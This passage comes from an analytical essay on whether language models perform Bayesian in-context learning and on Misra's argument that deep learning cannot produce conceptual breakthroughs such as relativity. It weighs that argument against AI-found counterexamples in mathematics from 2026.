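But a Bayesian who makes different assumptions about the data can also fail this test. Someone who suspects that the coin may be swapped partway through will give recent flips more weight, and will predict the hundredth flip differently from the next one. Ordinary text is full of such changes, so a model trained on it may learn to allow for them. The results count against Bayesian updating with a fixed coin, which the label-switching formula describes, but they do not rule out a Bayesian model in which the hidden state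 can change, like the process in the second wind tunnel.

Gupta and colleagues found this kind of recency effect in their coin-flip study. They showed models 50 flips of a coin that favoured heads, then 50 of one that favoured tails. The standard Beta update did not fit the models' predictions well. Multiplying α and β by a factor γ slightly below 1 before adding each new flip, so that flips count for less as they get older, fit better. With γ = 0.9 and a Beta(1, 1) prior, the predicted probability of heads is 0.44 after three heads followed by three tails, and 0.56 after the reverse order. The standard update gives 0.5 in both cases.

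Their results also bear on the claim that larger models adapt faster. Across the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference to how well the models learned a coin's bias from examples, and the largest often did worse than the smaller ones. Every model they tested also favoured heads before seeing any flips. *BayesBench* guards against a related problem, a preference for one answer's wording, by having models answer only A or B and varying which letter stands for heads.

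Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order changes predictions and ask how much this reduces accuracy. They prove that a model's average error over different orderings is the error of its averaged prediction plus a penalty for using a single ordering. In the example with γ = 0.9, the two predictions average to the correct 0.5, and the penalty is only about 0.012 bits per flip. A model can therefore be sensitive to order and still predict almost as well as an exact Bayesian.

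After 256 examples, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters came within 0.020 and 0.011 bits of the Bayesian prediction for coin flips, and within 0.039 and 0.022 bits for a choice among four symbols. The researchers first mixed 1% of an even distribution into each prediction to avoid probabilities near zero. After that many examples, though, the observed frequencies are almost the same as the Bayesian prediction. If 179 of 256 flips are heads, the frequency is 0.699 and the Bayesian prediction is 0.698.

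Short prompts make it easier to distinguish Bayesian predictions from observed frequencies. After one example, the observed frequency gives zero probability to every symbol that has not yet appeared, whereas a Bayesian prediction gives those symbols some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models also give them some probability, and that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies, most clearly when there were few examples. On a harder task, predicting numbers that follow a noisy straight line, the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100.

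### Bayesian by definition

A good fit to a Bayesian formula does not show that a model works in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how predictions improve with the number of examples, assuming that the model is approximately Bayesian. On GPT-2 models of different sizes, the formula was as accurate as existing ones, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian explanation. Its advantage is that its terms have a meaning, such as the prior for each task and the efficiency of learning.

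A perfectly trained predictor is also Bayesian by definition, whatever computation produces its answers. Suppose each training sequence comes from a hidden task, such as one of the codes. Cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the true probabilities, so the best prediction is an average of the predictions for each possible task, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. This has the same form as the formula of Xie and colleagues, with tasks in place of concepts. In their first wind-tunnel paper, Agarwal and colleagues prove that this average is optimal and note that the result applies to any architecture, given unlimited data and capacity. Experiments are needed to measure how close a trained model gets to this ideal.

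On some simple tasks, transformers do not come close to the Bayesian answer. Dalal and colleagues trained them to distinguish arbitrary codes from functions that give the remainder when ax + b is divided by 17. A model with 2.8 million parameters missed the Bayesian entropy by 1.11 bits, and one with 25 million missed it by 1.12. The larger design came within 0.008 bits on a similar task that needed only addition. The researchers leave open whether a different training method would succeed.

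## How was the paper received, and does it show a limit on AI?

The paper reached a wide audience mainly through talks and a podcast. In the October 2025 episode *Columbia CS Professor*, one of the hosts called a talk Misra gave at MIT the best he had seen on how language models work. Misra returned to the podcast in March 2026 to discuss the wind-tunnel results.

The podcast belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which is not a neutral judge. The notes to a16z's *Columbia CS Professor* disclose that the firm and its affiliates may hold investments in the companies discussed. a16z also donated the computing power for TokenProbe, a public Columbia website that shows a model's next-token probabilities and entropy as a prompt grows. Misra told The a16z Show that his group built the site after OpenAI stopped displaying such probabilities, and that his students invent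 query languages and use the site to watch models learn them. He trained the wind-tunnel models with the same donated computing power.

Little criticism of this paper has been published. Martin Casado, the a16z partner who interviewed Misra, recalled early readers insisting that language models are not Bayesian, or that anything can be called Bayesian. Misra attributed these reactions to the long-running dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians, but he granted that the critics might have a point and designed the wind tunnel experiments to answer them. He cited a Google Research paper on teaching language models to do Bayesian updating properly as a sign that opinion is moving his way. That is weak support, because the need for such teaching suggests that the models did not already update properly.

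### The paper's own predictions

Dalal and Misra use their model to explain chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A problem may be unlike anything in the training data even though each of its steps is familiar. For example, 17 × 24 may not appear in the training data, but 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 probably do. Each step is added to the prompt and leads to a row of the matrix that training has covered better. This reasonably explains an effect researchers already knew about. Dalal and Misra add that chain of thought is a type of in-context learning, so the label-switching results apply to it. But models now write out their steps without being given worked examples, so the formula has no examples to count.

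They also suggest that predictive entropy could help with hallucinations, which are false statements generated by models. They interpret low entropy as confidence and prove that a more concentrated distribution has lower entropy. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.16 bits, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have 1.49. This is a standard fact about entropy, and it doesn't show whether the most likely token is true. Llama 3, for example, was highly confident when it reused the false name for the Federal Reserve chairman.

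Another part of the same theorem shows that cross-entropy rises when a prediction becomes more concentrated than the true distribution, so pushing a model towards low entropy can make its predictions worse. Entropy is useful when a model has learned to spread its predictions when it lacks information, but it doesn't reveal the errors that Misra (2025), in *Language models*, describes as confident hallucination.

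In the February version, Dalal and Misra made one forecast, that long-context models with the same next-token design were unlikely to match the accuracy of short-context ones. GPT-4 had begun to accept prompts of 128,000 tokens, which raised the number of rows in the matrix from about 10^37,592 to 10^601,468. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, since current models accept far longer prompts than GPT-3.5 did and are far more accurate.

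A narrower claim, that a model of fixed size becomes less accurate as its prompt gets longer, is more plausible, but the number of rows in the table does not establish it. Even at 8,000 tokens, the table is far too large to store, so a model has to rely on regularities, and some of these, such as copying a name from earlier in the prompt, work at any length. In the September version, Dalal and Misra dropped the section on long contexts and wrote only that the early parts of a long prompt may lose influence. Their conclusion still lists large context windows among the problems that their model explains.

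### Could a language model have discovered relativity?

Misra made his main argument for a limit on AI after the paper. The September version only hints at it by listing a lack of causal understanding among the weaknesses of language models.

He starts from the idea that training compresses the world's text into a "manifold", a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Columbia CS Professor* quotes the claim that "these models navigate, they do not create", meaning that a model can combine known ideas in new ways by moving along this surface, but cannot leave it or make another.

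Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, argues that deep learning picks up the statistics of its data but not the program behind them. The argument uses two measures of complexity. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable data are, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates them. The digits of π look random by Shannon entropy, at 3.32 bits each, but their Kolmogorov complexity is very low because a few lines of code can produce them all from the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

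His main example comes from physics. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the aether in their theory by proposing that moving objects contract just enough to hide the motion. Einstein gave up absolute time instead. Misra holds that a language model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power. It could refine the old theory and connect existing results creatively, but it could not replace the concepts. Casado suggested that this is because most of the text would support the old theory. Misra agreed and said that a model would treat the contrary evidence as an anomaly.

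The cut-off date needs correcting. Einstein abandoned absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908, so a library ending in 1914 would contain both ideas and lack only general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

Misra concludes that general intelligence needs two things that larger models alone won't provide. The first is continual learning. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't retain what it learns in one conversation for the next, and changing the weights risks erasing what it learned earlier.

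The second is an understanding of causes. Misra draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals. A falling barometer predicts rain, which is an association. Pushing the needle down by hand is an intervention, and it brings no rain. A counterfactual question is whether it would have rained yesterday if the air pressure had stayed high. Misra thinks deep learning handles only associations, though he expects language models to be part of whatever comes next.

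### Does the limit follow?

The matrix alone doesn't imply a limit on AI. Anyone or anything that writes text one token at a time has some probability of writing each token after each prompt, and these probabilities make up a matrix. In 1905, Einstein's matrix would have had a row for "Why did Michelson and Morley find nothing?", and that row would have led to relativity. To argue for a limit, Misra needs a further premise about which rows a trained model can produce.

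Theorem 1 could imply a limit on AI if every new row is a weighted average of learned rows, because a token's probability in the new row then cannot exceed its highest probability in the learned rows. But real models do not average probabilities. Combining logits describes them better, and it removes this ceiling. Suppose one prompt gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Averaging the probabilities leaves C at 0.4, but averaging the logits raises it to 0.47.

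Even a model that did average probabilities could write something new. With a choice between two familiar words at each of 100 steps, it could produce 2^100 passages, about 10^30, nearly all of them new. Einstein could explain relativity largely in words that physicists already used. The difficulty is finding the right passage among so many, and the averaging rule does not show that a model can't find it.

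The argument from π has a similar gap. A model that learned to compute π would predict every digit and reduce its cross-entropy to zero, so the training objective rewards finding the program. Whether training finds it is an empirical question, and the wind-tunnel experiments give mixed evidence. A small transformer learned a rule that works for unseen codes, but larger ones did badly on the remainder functions, which a very short program can also compute.

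Models are also no longer trained only to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This rewards success rather than matching how often people write each continuation, so a line of reasoning that people almost never write can become the model's most likely output. A program that checks proofs also supplies information that the training text lacked. Misra partly allows for this, since he says models can improve themselves up to a point, but not indefinitely without outside information.

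A checker also makes large searches worthwhile. If a model finds the right idea in one of every 1,000 independent attempts on average, it has a better than 99.99% chance of finding it at least once in 10,000 attempts. Good checkers exist for proofs and for much computer code, but physicists have to wait for measurements to test a new theory of gravity.

Misra's two missing ingredients are real weaknesses, but a model can partly make up for them without a new architecture. It can keep notes and read them in later conversations. Its training text describes many experiments, which are interventions, and it can carry out its own if it can run code.

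Misra discussed one such case on The a16z Show. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had described how a language model searched for Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model worked through one odd-numbered case after another and recorded what it had learned from each, which Misra called a hacked version of continual learning. The model eventually got stuck, and Knuth used its solutions to write a general proof. Misra took this as confirmation of his view, arguing that the mathematics was already well represented in the model's manifold and that Knuth had to create a new manifold.

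Nobody can say beforehand what a model's manifold contains, so any success can be taken to show that the answer was already there, and then no success can count against the theory. Misra's relativity test is more useful because it specifies a discovery in advance.

### The evidence from 2026

At the start of the year, Misra's view was close to that of people building the models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* summarises a January interview in which Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, said he didn't think models were ready to make novel discoveries.

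In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. The model found arrangements that break this rule for some ε. The number theorist Will Sawin then raised ε to more than 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*.

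The proof impressed mathematicians. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. But its ideas were not entirely new. Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* and trace its underlying ideas to earlier mathematicians. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* says the model cleverly combined ideas from several subfields but used no genuinely new technique.

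All this is consistent with Misra's view, since he expects models to connect existing results creatively. The disproof is harder to reconcile with Casado's suggestion that a model will always follow the majority view in its training text. MAA says the AI succeeded because it started from the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong and tried known approaches until one worked. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman also credits persistence, saying that AIs can work for longer and on less promising approaches without getting overwhelmed.

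Persistence may not explain the next major result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that polynomials define from a space to itself. If a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near each point, and the conjecture held that another polynomial map then reverses it everywhere. The counterexample, found in July with Anthropic's model Fable, showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's view that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The discovery may well have taken ingenuity, but it produced a surprising example within ordinary algebra rather than a new conceptual framework.

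Both results are counterexamples, which require finding only one suitable object. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted told Scientific American that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer mathematically.

Even a proof that settles a famous question might not meet Misra's standard, because it could rely on existing concepts. To resemble what Einstein did, it would have to introduce new concepts that change how mathematicians see the subject.

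Misra had distinguished proving theorems from other kinds of insight before any of these results. Columbia University's *Talks & Media* lists his February 2026 essay, *AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter*. Being unable to pick which theorems matter is a different limit from the one in the relativity argument, since a mathematician can be excellent at choosing problems without ever founding a new framework.

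A failure on the relativity test would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1905 than current models train on, so a model trained only on that text might fail just because it was weak. Nearly every physicist of the time also failed to find relativity, and Misra himself calls the test a high bar. Even repeated failures would leave open whether a better model could succeed, though a single success would refute his claim.
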